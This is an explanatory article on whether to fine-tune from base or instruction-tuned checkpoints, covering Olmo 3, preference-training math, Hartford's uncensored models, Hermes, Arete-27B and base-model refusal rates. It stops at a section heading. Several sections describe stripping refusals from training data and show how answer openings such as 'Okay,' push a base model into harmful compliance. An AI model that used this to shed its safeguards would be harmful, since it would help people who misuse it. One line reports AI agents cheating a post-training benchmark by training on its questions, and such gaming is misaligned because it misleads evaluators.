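# Fine-tuning from base or instruction-tuned checkpoints: which values a model inherits

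## What are base and instruct checkpoints, and why does the starting point matter?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on new data. Few people who fine-tune could afford to train a model from scratch, so they download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). Developers often publish the same model at more than one point in its training. A base checkpoint contains the weights after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. An instruct checkpoint contains the weights after post-training, in which the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, declines some of them and presents itself under a name. A fine-tuner who starts from the instruct checkpoint inherits the developer's choices about all of this behavior, while one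 who starts from the base checkpoint inherits only some of them and has to make the rest.

### One model, stage by stage

Most developers publish too little to show when in training a model acquires a disposition. This is easier to trace in Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the data, code and checkpoints for every stage of training its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

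In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, academic PDFs and similar text, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct token more likely. Mid-training continues this process on a much smaller, selected mix with a lot of mathematics, code and question answering. Ai2 also included instructions and worked reasoning in this mix, so even the base checkpoint was trained on assistant-like text. A third stage trains the model to handle long documents, and Ai2 publishes the resulting weights as Olmo 3 Base.

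Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Ai2 made two main assistants from the same base: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. For the smaller Think model, over 70% of the SFT examples are mathematics, science and code. About 4% (90,000 of 2.27 million) are safety prompts, and 290 examples concern the model's identity. Other models wrote many of the example answers, including the Chinese models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Ai2 filtered out answers that named other developers and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, presumably because distillation (training one model on another's outputs) can pass on the teacher's persona and opinions as well as its skills.

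The next stage, preference optimisation, makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. For Think, the preferred answer in each pair came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion, so the pairs mainly contrast good reasoning with bad. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and software scores them by checking a result, running code against tests or passing the answer to another language model to grade.

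For the 7B Think model, the stages and the published weights line up like this:

| Stage | Training material | Published checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | intermediate checkpoints |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens | end-of-stage checkpoint |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | Olmo-3-1025-7B (base) |
| SFT | 2.27 million examples | Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT |
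| Preference optimisation | 200,000 prompts | Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO |
| RL | about 105,000 prompts | Olmo-3-7B-Think |

SFT may have mattered more for refusals than the later post-training stages, judging by the team's safety evaluation. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scored 89.5 after SFT, 89.9 after preference optimisation and 87.6 at the end. Think 7B scored lower after SFT, at 65.8, and rose to 70.7.

Few developers publish the whole chain of checkpoints, though *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents another release of this kind. The model card for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base* lists three checkpoints from one training run: TrueBase, saved at 10 trillion tokens; Base, saved at 17 trillion, after mid-training; and Preview, a lightly post-trained chat model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no published base version, so people fine-tuning it can't choose to start from one.

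### How each checkpoint continues a request

When they run, base and instruct checkpoints both continue a sequence of tokens, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open-weight models.

Suppose someone types "How do I open a pin-tumbler lock without the key?" (The continuations described here are invented.) A base checkpoint continues with text that might plausibly follow that sentence on a web page. It might treat the question as the start of a forum post, add that the landlord is away until Monday, and then write a reply from another member and a third post about bolt cutters. Or it might list five more questions from a locksmith's website. An instruct checkpoint would respond to the question. It might give the steps, probably with a remark about opening only one's own locks, or politely refuse and suggest calling a locksmith. Which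 response is more likely depends on the developer's post-training.

A base checkpoint will also answer questions if the preceding text makes an answer the natural continuation. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked base models about topics such as immigration and abortion, adding only the word "Response:" after each question. A reply in the forum thread *Base or Instruct version of LLM for fine tuning?* recommends another method, few-shot prompting, in which the user writes several solved examples before the new question.

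In the input to an instruct checkpoint, special markers separate the turns of a conversation. Software converts the conversation into a single string before the model processes it, following a chat template that specifies which tokens open and close the user's turn and which open the assistant's. Templates can differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both started from Mistral-7B, but the first encloses the user's message in a pair of instruction tags and the second labels each turn with the speaker's role. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes instruct models drastically worse. Without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, an instruct model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, much as a base checkpoint would.

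Ettinger and colleagues tried leaving these template tokens in the mid-training data. The resulting models produced the tokens constantly, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer pick out the answers. The team then removed the tokens from the mid-training data and saved them for SFT. A fine-tuner who starts from Olmo 3 Base therefore has to choose and teach a template, whereas one who starts from an instruct release does best to keep the template it came with.

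Many fine-tuners use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the downloaded weights and trains a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA, where B is, say, 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. Training changes only A and B, which together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. BA can still change the model's behaviour considerably, but it is a correction to one particular W, so the resulting file, called an adapter, is of no use without the checkpoint it corrects.

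### The trouble with the word "base"

People who publish adapters and other fine-tuned models record the parent checkpoint, which Hugging Face's model pages list in a field called `base_model`. The name can mislead, because the parent can be any model, including one that has already been instruction-tuned. The example value in Hugging Face's *Model Cards* is zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model two training stages beyond Mistral-7B, as the checkpoint list in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) shows. On Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think DPO*, the same field lists the SFT checkpoint.

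Marketing also blurs the distinction between base and instruct checkpoints. When Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July 2026, it called the model "a good open-weights base for customization". In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) sent the model ordinary chat requests and got back a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle and a detailed description of the picture, which a model with only pretraining would be unlikely to produce so readily.

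Researchers use the word just as loosely. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, uses Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct as the "base model" for its language experiments. To know whether a finding about a "base model" applies to pretrained weights, readers have to look up the exact checkpoint and how its developer trained it.

### Why the start shows in the result

Inheritance is easiest to see in preference training, because its usual form includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard objective: find the model with the highest expected reward, minus β times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions lie. Here it is the average of log(new/start) over the new model's answers, and it is zero only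 when the two models agree. The ideal solution has a simple form:

new(y|x) = start(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In this formula, x is the prompt and y is one complete answer. The model gives answer y with probability start(y|x) before this training and new(y|x) afterwards. The reward r(x,y) measures how good the answer is, and it comes from a reward model or is derived from people's choices between pairs of answers. The positive number β controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. Z(x) is the sum of start(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

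For a given prompt, the objective is the average of r − β log(new/start) over the new model's answers. This equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and the right-hand side of the formula. Z does not depend on the new model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the new model equals the right-hand side.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the ideal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, whatever the starting model was. With the penalty, each answer's probability under the starting model is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer that had zero probability before training still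 has zero afterwards, however high its reward.

In a made-up example using the lock question again, checkpoint A refuses with probability 0.90 and checkpoint B with probability 0.05. Both undergo the same training, in which, for simplicity, all complying answers earn one reward and all refusals another, and r/β is 2 higher for complying. Z cancels in the odds of complying versus refusing, so training multiplies those odds by exp(2), about 7.4, for each checkpoint.

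| Illustrative numbers | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing before training | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Odds of complying before training | 0.10/0.90 = 0.11 | 0.95/0.05 = 19 |
| Odds of complying after training | 0.82 | 140 |
| Probability of complying after training | about 45% | about 99% |

After identical training, A still refuses more often than it complies. The odds of complying are 171 times higher for B than for A both before and after training. To bring A up to 99% as well, the fine-tuner would need an r/β of about 7.1, through a larger difference in reward or a smaller β. However, A's compliance rate rose by 35 percentage points and B's by only 4, so someone who looked only at the size of the change could easily mistake A for the better starting point.

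The "start" in the formula is the checkpoint where preference training begins. Rafailov and colleagues start from a model fresh from SFT and call it the "base reference policy", another ambiguous use of "base". Running preference training directly on an instruct release ties the result to the developer's post-trained behaviour. Fine-tuners who begin with base weights normally do SFT first and tie the result to that model, so the base checkpoint's own leanings affect the result indirectly, through the SFT model.

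Real training does not fully reach the ideal solution, and some methods have no KL penalty. SimPO, a preference method that Bhatia and colleagues tested, uses no reference model. Ettinger and colleagues left the KL term out of Olmo 3's RL stage and describe omitting it as common practice. The formula therefore does not cover that stage.

RL may keep a model close to its starting checkpoint even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, once with SFT and once with RL without a KL penalty. RL improved performance on the new task while barely changing scores on unrelated benchmarks. SFT reached similar performance on the new task but substantially lowered those scores. They attribute the difference to RL learning from answers the model has just produced, which mostly reweights what was already likely. By the same logic,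 if a checkpoint almost never complies with some request, RL will rarely find a complying answer to reward.

### Supervised fine-tuning has no such anchor

SFT minimises the average of −log new(y|x) over the example answers, an expression that does not include the starting model. With long enough training, a large enough model would copy the examples on those prompts whether it started from a base or an instruct checkpoint. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore conclude that SFT can move a model arbitrarily far from its starting point.

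Short training and small steps usually prevent this. Ai2 went through its SFT data for Olmo 3 Think only twice, to avoid overfitting. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) cites earlier findings that a lower learning rate, which means smaller steps, preserves more of a model's general abilities. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports direct measurements from models fine-tuned on GSM8K under a wide range of settings. Most ended within a KL divergence of 0.3 per token from their starting point, and safety and helpfulness scores fell more in the models that moved further. This divergence is modest for one token but adds up over a long answer. GSM8K is also a small, narrow data set, so training on millions of varied conversations will probably move a model further.

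A fine-tuner can anchor the model to its starting checkpoint by adding a KL term with weight λ to the loss, as *PG-SFT* (2026) describes. The training target at each token is then a weighted average of the example's token, with weight 1/(1+λ), and the starting model's own distribution, with weight λ/(1+λ). Suppose the first token of the reply to the lock question decides whether the model complies or refuses, and every example complies. With λ = 1, training would move checkpoint A toward a compliance rate of 55% and checkpoint B toward 97.5%. With λ = 0, which is ordinary SFT, training would move both toward 100%, and any remaining difference between them would depend only on the length of training and the size of the steps.

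This applies only to prompts that the fine-tuning examples cover. A few thousand customer-service dialogues may contain no questions about locks, abortion or who made the model. The fine-tuned model answers such questions as the starting checkpoint would have, except to the extent that training on other prompts also changes these answers.

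## Why do some fine-tuners start from base weights and others from instruct releases?

The starting checkpoint determines how a model behaves in situations the fine-tuner's own examples don't cover. Some fine-tuners don't want to inherit an upstream developer's refusals, persona or opinions, so they start from base weights and build their own assistant. Others start from an instruct release because repeating the developer's work would cost too much, or because they like the result.

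### Hartford's argument for uncensored models

In *Uncensored Models* (2023), the developer Eric Hartford explained why open assistants such as Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM declined some requests. Their makers had trained a base model like LLaMA on answers written by ChatGPT. Some of those answers were refusals, so the new model learned when to refuse and how to word a refusal. One prompt in WizardLM's data is to imagine being a spy and hide the words "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotes about success, and the answer is a refusal to help with espionage. Hartford also thought that ChatGPT's answers passed on a liberal American outlook.

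Hartford deleted as many refusals and biased answers as possible from the data, then repeated WizardLM's original training from the base LLaMA weights. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took about a day on four GPUs. Hartford could repeat the training because WizardLM's makers had published their data and procedure. Few upstream developers now publish their post-training data, so a fine-tuner can rarely repeat a current model's training with the refusals left out. Starting from base weights also doesn't guarantee a model free of inherited refusals, since some base models refuse before any post-training.

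Hartford calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and adds that alignment (Hartford's word for refusals and value leanings together) protects the company behind the service from legal trouble and bad press. The post's four arguments are for letting people also have models without this alignment, mainly ones they download and run themselves.

One of Hartford's arguments is that American popular culture is only one among many. Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each have their own model, and Hartford sees no reason for OpenAI's choices to be the default. A reader objected in the comments on Hartford's post that refusals are fairly easy to spot but bias is not, and that deleting the "biased" answers may just push the model in another direction. Hartford could accept most of this, since the argument is for many models with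 different leanings, none of which has to be neutral. But a religious group that built on the filtered WizardLM would inherit Hartford's judgement about which answers were biased, along with whatever LLaMA learned in pretraining.

Refusals also get in the way of lawful work. Hartford's main example is a novelist whose characters commit murder and torture. The post also defends erotic role-play and plain curiosity, arguing that wanting to know how to build a bomb is different from building one. But a novelist and a criminal can type the same request, and a model that never refuses will help both. People share many such models. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face to track models with weakened safeguards, and tested some of these models on unsafe prompts, including ones about election disinformation and crime. The number of repositories is weak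 evidence of how much harm the models do, and Hartford would reply that the knowledge itself is legal. Still, the novelist only needs a model that will write dark scenes, and that takes a much smaller change than removing every refusal.

The third argument is about ownership. "It's *my* computer, it should do what I want," Hartford writes, and compares the model to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife. Cognitive Computations, a group that Hartford founded, lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its core values. The comparison supports an owner's freedom to change a model at home, but it is a weaker defence of publishing the changed model, because the people whom other users might harm never agreed to the risk. Hartford holds the user responsible. The model card for QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, one of the models from the post, warns that the model has no guardrails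 and that users are responsible for whatever they do with it. That may be enough for an insult or a lurid story, but it does less for the victim of a serious crime, who may never find out who ran the model.

### Composable alignment

Hartford's last argument is for "composable alignment", which means training a helpful model without built-in refusals or values, then adding values separately so that different groups can choose their own. The WizardLM card suggests adding them with a LoRA adapter trained on human preferences. A church and a crime writer could then share one model and attach different adapters, or none. Hartford concludes, "Without an unaligned base, we have nothing to build alignment on top of." By "base" Hartford means an instruction-tuned model with its refusals removed.

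The plan is weak as a safety measure because anyone who downloads the shared model can leave the adapter off, though Hartford would count that as a benefit. It is also difficult for people who do want the values, because preference training with a KL penalty reweights answers the model already gives, and a model that has seen no refusals in training may hardly ever refuse. Suppose it refuses a dangerous request 1% of the time and a group wants 99%. Training has to multiply the odds of refusing by 9,801, which takes a reward difference of 9.2β. If the model already refused half the time, 4.6β would be enough. The group could first teach refusals with SFT, but then it would need its own examples of good refusals, much as it would if it began from base weights.

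A model also doesn't need to be free of values before someone can give it new ones. Nous Research showed this in 2026 by training different political answers directly into a released Chinese model (described below). Composability is more useful to someone who wants to switch between several sets of values than to someone who wants just one.

### Hermes: a full assistant on someone else's base

The company Nous Research has taken Hartford's general idea much further with its Hermes models. Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024), in *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, started from the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained them on about 390 million tokens they had selected. They filtered refusals out of the data, and role-play made up 6.1% of what remained, nearly as much as mathematics.

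Their reason was that a model should follow its instructions "*exactly* and neutrally", and that guardrails belong in the systems built around it. A hospital's software, for instance, could check the model's answers before patients see them, while a novelist's would not need to. "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime," they write. The argument works best for companies that build such systems, since someone who runs the bare weights on a laptop has no surrounding system unless they make one.

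Hermes 3 takes its persona largely from the system prompt, a message that sets out the model's role before the conversation begins. When the prompt is empty, the 405B model does not necessarily behave like a helpful assistant. This is convenient for a writer who wants to supply a character, but probably a nuisance for someone who expects an ordinary chatbot.

Starting from base also meant Nous Research had to teach instruction-following itself, and Meta had done this better. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, Hermes 3 8B scored 62.25 and Meta's 8B Instruct release scored 80.15. The gap was much smaller for the 405B models, where Hermes 3 scored 84.87 and Meta's release scored 87.09. Hermes 3 was ahead on some other tests, including AGIEval, a collection of human exams, where its 70B version scored 56.18 and Meta's scored 48.26.

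*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger data set for the next generation, with about 5 million examples and 19 billion tokens, mostly worked reasoning. The 70B and 405B models again started from Llama 3.1, but the 14B model started from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base. Nous Research advertised the result as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". Its later *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a 36B model in the same line, built on Seed-OSS-36B-Base, so Nous Research has continued to prefer base weights through several changes of upstream developer.

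### How Nous Research measures refusals

Teknium and colleagues wrote RefusalBench, a set of 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse, to test whether Hermes 4 refused less than other models. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was a refusal. (A separate benchmark, also called *RefusalBench* (2025), tests whether models decline selectively when they answer from source material.) Models score by answering in most categories, but by refusing in three: specific harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. So the company wants the model itself to refuse some requests, even though it says guardrails belong outside the model.

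Hermes 4 405B scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering and 43.2 otherwise. Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7, GPT-5 scored 11.34 and Grok 4 scored 51.3. Nous Research's post-training therefore seems to have left far fewer refusals than Meta's did on the same pretrained model. However, the score counts some answers and some refusals as successes, so a model that answered everything would not score 100, and two models with equal scores could differ a lot on the three categories that matter most. It also measures only how often a model declines, not the values in the answers it gives.

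The 14B model allows the closest comparison, because Nous Research and Alibaba started from the same base checkpoint. Each cell in the table shows the score with reasoning, then the score without it.

| Test | Hermes 4 14B | Alibaba's Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench | 74.3 / 39.9 | 42.2 / 23.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 74.8 / 78.8 | 91.6 / 92.1 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 55.4 / 11.0 | 77.5 / 28.5 |
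| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.5 / 35.0 | 61.2 / 29.2 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 61.6 / 35.5 | 66.6 / 51.6 |
| EQBench3 (emotional understanding) | 77.2 / 58.0 | 74.8 / 69.7 |

Hermes refused less, but it was clearly worse at mathematics and following instructions. Reasoning nearly doubled both models' RefusalBench scores without changing their weights, an effect about as large as the difference between the two companies' training. The table doesn't show what would have happened if Nous Research had trained Alibaba's finished release on the Hermes data. That model might have kept more of its mathematical ability, but also more of its refusals.

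### Fiction and role-play

Writers have reason to avoid an assistant that interrupts a story to say it is an AI. Teknium and colleagues gave Hermes 4 and competing models fictional prompts and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often added such disclaimers, whereas Hermes 4 usually stayed in character. They also changed the label that introduces the model's turn from "assistant" to "me". With a suitable system prompt, Hermes 4 then often wrote as a first-person peer, with fewer disclaimers and a steadier voice. These are the developers' own observations of selected conversations, so they are better evidence that the model can behave this way than of how often it does.

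Starting from base weights doesn't guarantee better prose, however. In the table above, Hermes 4 14B scored lower than Alibaba's release on creative writing, and by a wide margin without reasoning. Writing a good torture scene seems to require a lot of good training data as well as a willingness to write one. Some creative fine-tuners therefore start from an instruct release, which already converses well, so a few examples can change its voice and subject matter. *Brie Llama 3.2 3B*, for example, is a LoRA adapter for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and its maker uses a small, hand-selected data set to specialise the model in continental philosophy and creative thinking.

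### INTELLECT-3 and the wish to own the recipe

Some fine-tuners start from base for reasons other than refusals. Prime Intellect, which sells tools for training models, wanted to show that people outside the largest laboratories could do all of post-training themselves. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model by the Chinese developer Z.ai. They trained it with a broad round of SFT on conversation and reasoning, a second round on tool use, and then large-scale RL on mathematics, code, science, logic, web research and software engineering. Prime Intellect published the recipe along with the weights. In its announcement, also titled *INTELLECT-3*, the company looks forward to a future in which every company can be "an AI company" and no longer depends on models behind someone else's interface.

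Z.ai had post-trained the same base to make GLM-4.5-Air, a direct competitor to Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3. INTELLECT-3 scored higher on all six benchmarks that Prime Intellect reported, including AIME 2024 (90.8 against 84.6) and LiveCodeBench (69.3 against 61.5). The gap was smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (74.4 against 73.3). An outside team can therefore do better than the upstream developer from the same starting checkpoint, at least on reasoning tests. None of the six benchmarks measures refusals or values.

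Post-training INTELLECT-3 from Z.ai's base model took a lot of data and compute. The sources for the first round of SFT contain about 217 billion tokens, more than ten times the size of the Hermes 4 data set. The whole project, including trial runs, used a cluster of 512 H200 GPUs over two months, or roughly 740,000 GPU-hours if the cluster ran continuously. For its next model, *INTELLECT-3.1*, Prime Intellect continued RL from INTELLECT-3 instead of going back to Z.ai's base. Once it had a post-trained checkpoint it liked, it had the same reason as other developers to build on that checkpoint.

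Hermes 4 and INTELLECT-3 were both trained partly on the output of other developers' post-trained models. Teknium and colleagues generated some of Hermes 4's example answers with DeepSeek R1, and the main SFT sources for INTELLECT-3 contain reasoning by a later version of R1. ChatGPT's refusals reached WizardLM the same way. A fine-tuner who starts from base to avoid one company's values can bring in another's through the training data, and filtering out refusals doesn't remove subtler leanings.

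### Researchers who need a clean comparison

The upstream developer's post-training can confound researchers' results. Suppose a team wants to know whether training on a set of ethical advice columns teaches a model to refuse. If an instruct release already refuses 90% of the test prompts, a rise to 93% could mean that the columns have little effect or that the model had little room to change. The developer may also have trained on similar columns without disclosing it. A base checkpoint that refuses 10% of the prompts leaves more room for an effect and excludes the developer's undisclosed post-training data.

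The same logic applies to tests of how well someone can post-train a model. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes a benchmark that gives AI agents this job. The base models averaged 7.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026, raised the score to 23.2%, while the models' own developers had reached 51.1%. If the agents had started from the developers' instruct releases, most of the final score would have been the developers' work. Some agents still cheated by training on the benchmark's questions. The best agent in Clark's comparison from September 2025 had managed only 9.9%, and agents have improved a great deal since March, so these scores are out of date.

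Base checkpoints now include more assistant-like training than they did in Hartford's time. Researchers who want to start without any may need a checkpoint from before mid-training, and few developers publish those.

### The case for an instruct release

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to do one job, such as sorting support tickets or writing in a company's style, and have no objection to how it refuses requests. The advice in the forum thread *Base or Instruct version of LLM for fine tuning?*, where the person asking wanted to classify text, is to use the instruct version unless the model has to learn a new domain or needs significantly different alignment. The reply suggests making a test set, trying several models with prompts alone, and fine-tuning whichever does best. Base models respond poorly to plain prompts, so this procedure will nearly always lead to an instruct release.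 It may also show that a good prompt is enough without fine-tuning.

The most obvious advantage of starting from an instruct checkpoint is that it takes less compute. A base checkpoint has to learn how to hold a conversation, follow instructions and stop at the end of an answer before it can learn the fine-tuner's task, while an instruct checkpoint can already do all of this. In 2023 the difference was small enough for Hartford to ignore. He needed about 100 GPU-hours on four GPUs to turn a 7B base model into an assistant that was respectable for its time. In 2025 Nous Research used 4,454 GPU-hours on much faster chips to train Hermes 4 14B, and 71,616 to train the 405B version. The 14B model still lagged behind Alibaba's release.

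Developers' post-training recipes have become harder to copy. Interconnects, a newsletter about language models, describes how they changed. In 2022 and 2023 a typical recipe was SFT, then a reward model, then RL. By 2025 DeepSeek R1 had made large-scale RL on reasoning the centre of post-training. In 2026 some developers train many specialist models, each with its own SFT and RL, and then merge them into one. A fine-tuner who starts from base gives up the benefit of this training and has to reproduce whatever the task requires.

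A fine-tuner who starts from base weights can lose skills such as tool use. The developer of an instruct release may have used a great deal of RL to teach the model to call software in an exact format and recover when a call fails. In *Qwythos 27B v1*, the card for a 2026 community model, Empero AI advertises that the model keeps the full tool-calling format of Qwen3.5. Empero AI started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, trained all of the weights, and gave the model a new name through a sentence in the chat template. Qwythos is also "intentionally uncensored". Hartford started from base weights to get an uncensored model in 2023, but a fine-tuner who would lose valuable skills that way now has good reason to start from the instruct release and train against its refusals, with varying success.

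### Changing the values and keeping the skills: Arete-27B

Nous Research itself started from an instruct release for a project with a narrower aim than Hermes. *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes how the company trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to "reinforce Western values". Nous chose Qwen because it was the most capable model that people could run locally, and because it often refused or deflected politically sensitive questions or answered them from the Chinese government's point of view. Like Hartford, the company argues for a variety of outlooks. It worries that the leading laboratories share a similar worldview, so agents built on their models could all fail in the same way.

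According to *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (Razzaq, 2026), Nous trained the model using only SFT, on 29,236 answers from Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. Training processed about 53 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of the number used for each Hermes 4 model. Nous updated all of the language model's weights instead of using a shortcut like LoRA, so the compute savings came from the small data set.

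To measure the change, Nous Research wrote 803 prompts on subjects such as free expression, surveillance and democracy, and listed two to four facts that a good answer to each should include. Another model, Grok 4.7, checked every answer for those facts and for phrases that presented the Chinese state's account as true. It had to quote the phrase, and an answer that only reported the official position did not count. The share of answers with such phrases fell from 22% to 0.9%. Razzaq reports that it fell from 60% to 1% on free expression.

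Factual accuracy improved less. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average score rose from 2.32 to 2.98, while the teacher, Inkling, scored 3.96. After training, 216 of the 803 answers still scored 0 because they contained none of the required facts or contradicted at least one. A short round of SFT may be better at changing how a model frames a subject than at teaching it the facts. The model kept its skills. Its score on Nous Research's own agent benchmark went from 65.77% to 65.60%, and its score on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 67% to 70%.

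This is good evidence that a fine-tuner can change one family of answers without training a new assistant, but weaker evidence that the model's values changed. The test checks only for one government's framing, so a model that had swapped it for another government's would also pass. *Arete-27B* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, reports that all the training and test prompts were in English. Nobody has published results for questions in Chinese or Korean. The reader's objection to Hartford applies here too, although Nous Research is open about which direction it chose.

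### Keeping refusals, and having no choice

Some fine-tuners want to inherit the developer's safety behaviour. A phone shop training a support chatbot doesn't want to decide how it should respond to a customer who mentions suicide or asks for help with a weapon. If the shop starts from an instruct release, it gets the developer's answers, at least initially. If it started from base weights, it would have to train the model on its own answers, and Ai2 used about 90,000 safety prompts for the SFT of a single 7B model. The shop should still test the result, because fine-tuning on even harmless data such as school mathematics can lower a model's safety scores. Hartford's concession about public services also supports starting from an instruct release, since refusals benefit the public and the company most when anyone can use the chatbot.

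Sometimes the developer doesn't publish a base checkpoint, as with Qwen 3 32B. Fine-tuners can then use a different model, which may be weaker, or start from the instruct release and try to train away any behavior they don't want.

For a few companies, neither checkpoint is enough. Arcee AI recalls in *the trinity manifesto* that it used to post-train strong open base models heavily, which worked well for a while. On some demanding tasks, though, more post-training brought smaller and smaller gains, and the remaining errors came from abilities the base model lacked. Business customers were also asking where the base came from and what data it was trained on. Choosing between two checkpoints from the same pretraining run can't answer those questions, so Arcee AI began to pretrain its own models.

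The table lists the usual choices. There are exceptions in every row, especially among people who make uncensored models.

| Purpose | Usual start | What the fine-tuner hopes to keep or avoid |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant with its own refusal policy, such as Hermes | Base | Avoid the developer's refusals and persona |
| Demonstration of a complete post-training recipe, such as INTELLECT-3 | Base | Keep control of every step and credit for the result |
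| Research on what a data set or method teaches | Base, ideally from before mid-training | Avoid effects of unpublished post-training |
| Fiction and role-play | Base for large projects, instruct for small ones | Avoid disclaimers; keep fluent dialogue |
| Uncensored model | Base in Hartford's method; a release for some newer models | Avoid refusals; keep reasoning and tool use |
| New political leaning in a capable model, such as Arete-27B | Instruct | Avoid one set of answers; keep everything else |
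| Narrow business task | Instruct | Keep instruction-following; save data and computing time |
| Public-facing chatbot | Instruct | Keep the developer's refusals |

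## Do base models already refuse and act like assistants?

Many base checkpoints decline harmful requests and answer ordinary ones much as an assistant would, without any post-training. How often they refuse depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. Researchers disagree about the cause, partly because few developers disclose what is in their pretraining data.

### Refusal rates before post-training

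Some base models already refuse harmful requests, although researchers in 2024 commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models and the chat models made from them: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version is Vicuna 7B. They gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of these instructions and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the harm in a request, not just failing to answer.

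The team used a different prompt format for each base model. Qwen's base model worked with Qwen's chat template, which suggests that its training data included chat-formatted text. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's template, so the team changed the label for the model's turn from "model" to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA, they used only the labels "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:". They left out Vicuna's usual introduction, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, because it might have taught the base model how to behave.

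All three prompts thus indicated that an assistant was about to speak, and the 48% applies only to text of that kind. Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact figure, since small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot. In a follow-up test described in the comments on their post, Pythia 12B, an older research model, refused 13% of harmful requests with plain labels. With Vicuna's two-sentence introduction in front, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

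*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three more base models on harmful questions from the BeaverTails data set. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. These models came out in 2023 and 2024, so the result extends the finding to more developers but not to the newest base models.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied a more recent model, the 7B base version of Olmo 3, in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They supplied the first few tokens of each answer and let the model write the rest. The prompts came from XSTest, which mixes 200 unsafe requests with 250 safe ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a process on a computer. When the answer began with "I'm sorry", the model tended to refuse both kinds. When it began with "Okay" and a comma, the model gave harmful answers to 42.4% of the unsafe requests. When it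 began with a full stop, a blank line and then "Okay", the figure was 0.2%, and the model's refusals became about as selective as those of Ai2's finished assistants. The weights were the same each time, so it makes little sense to speak of a single refusal rate for a base model. A fine-tuner who wants to know what a base checkpoint will pass on should test it with several labels and openings.

### A shared refusal direction

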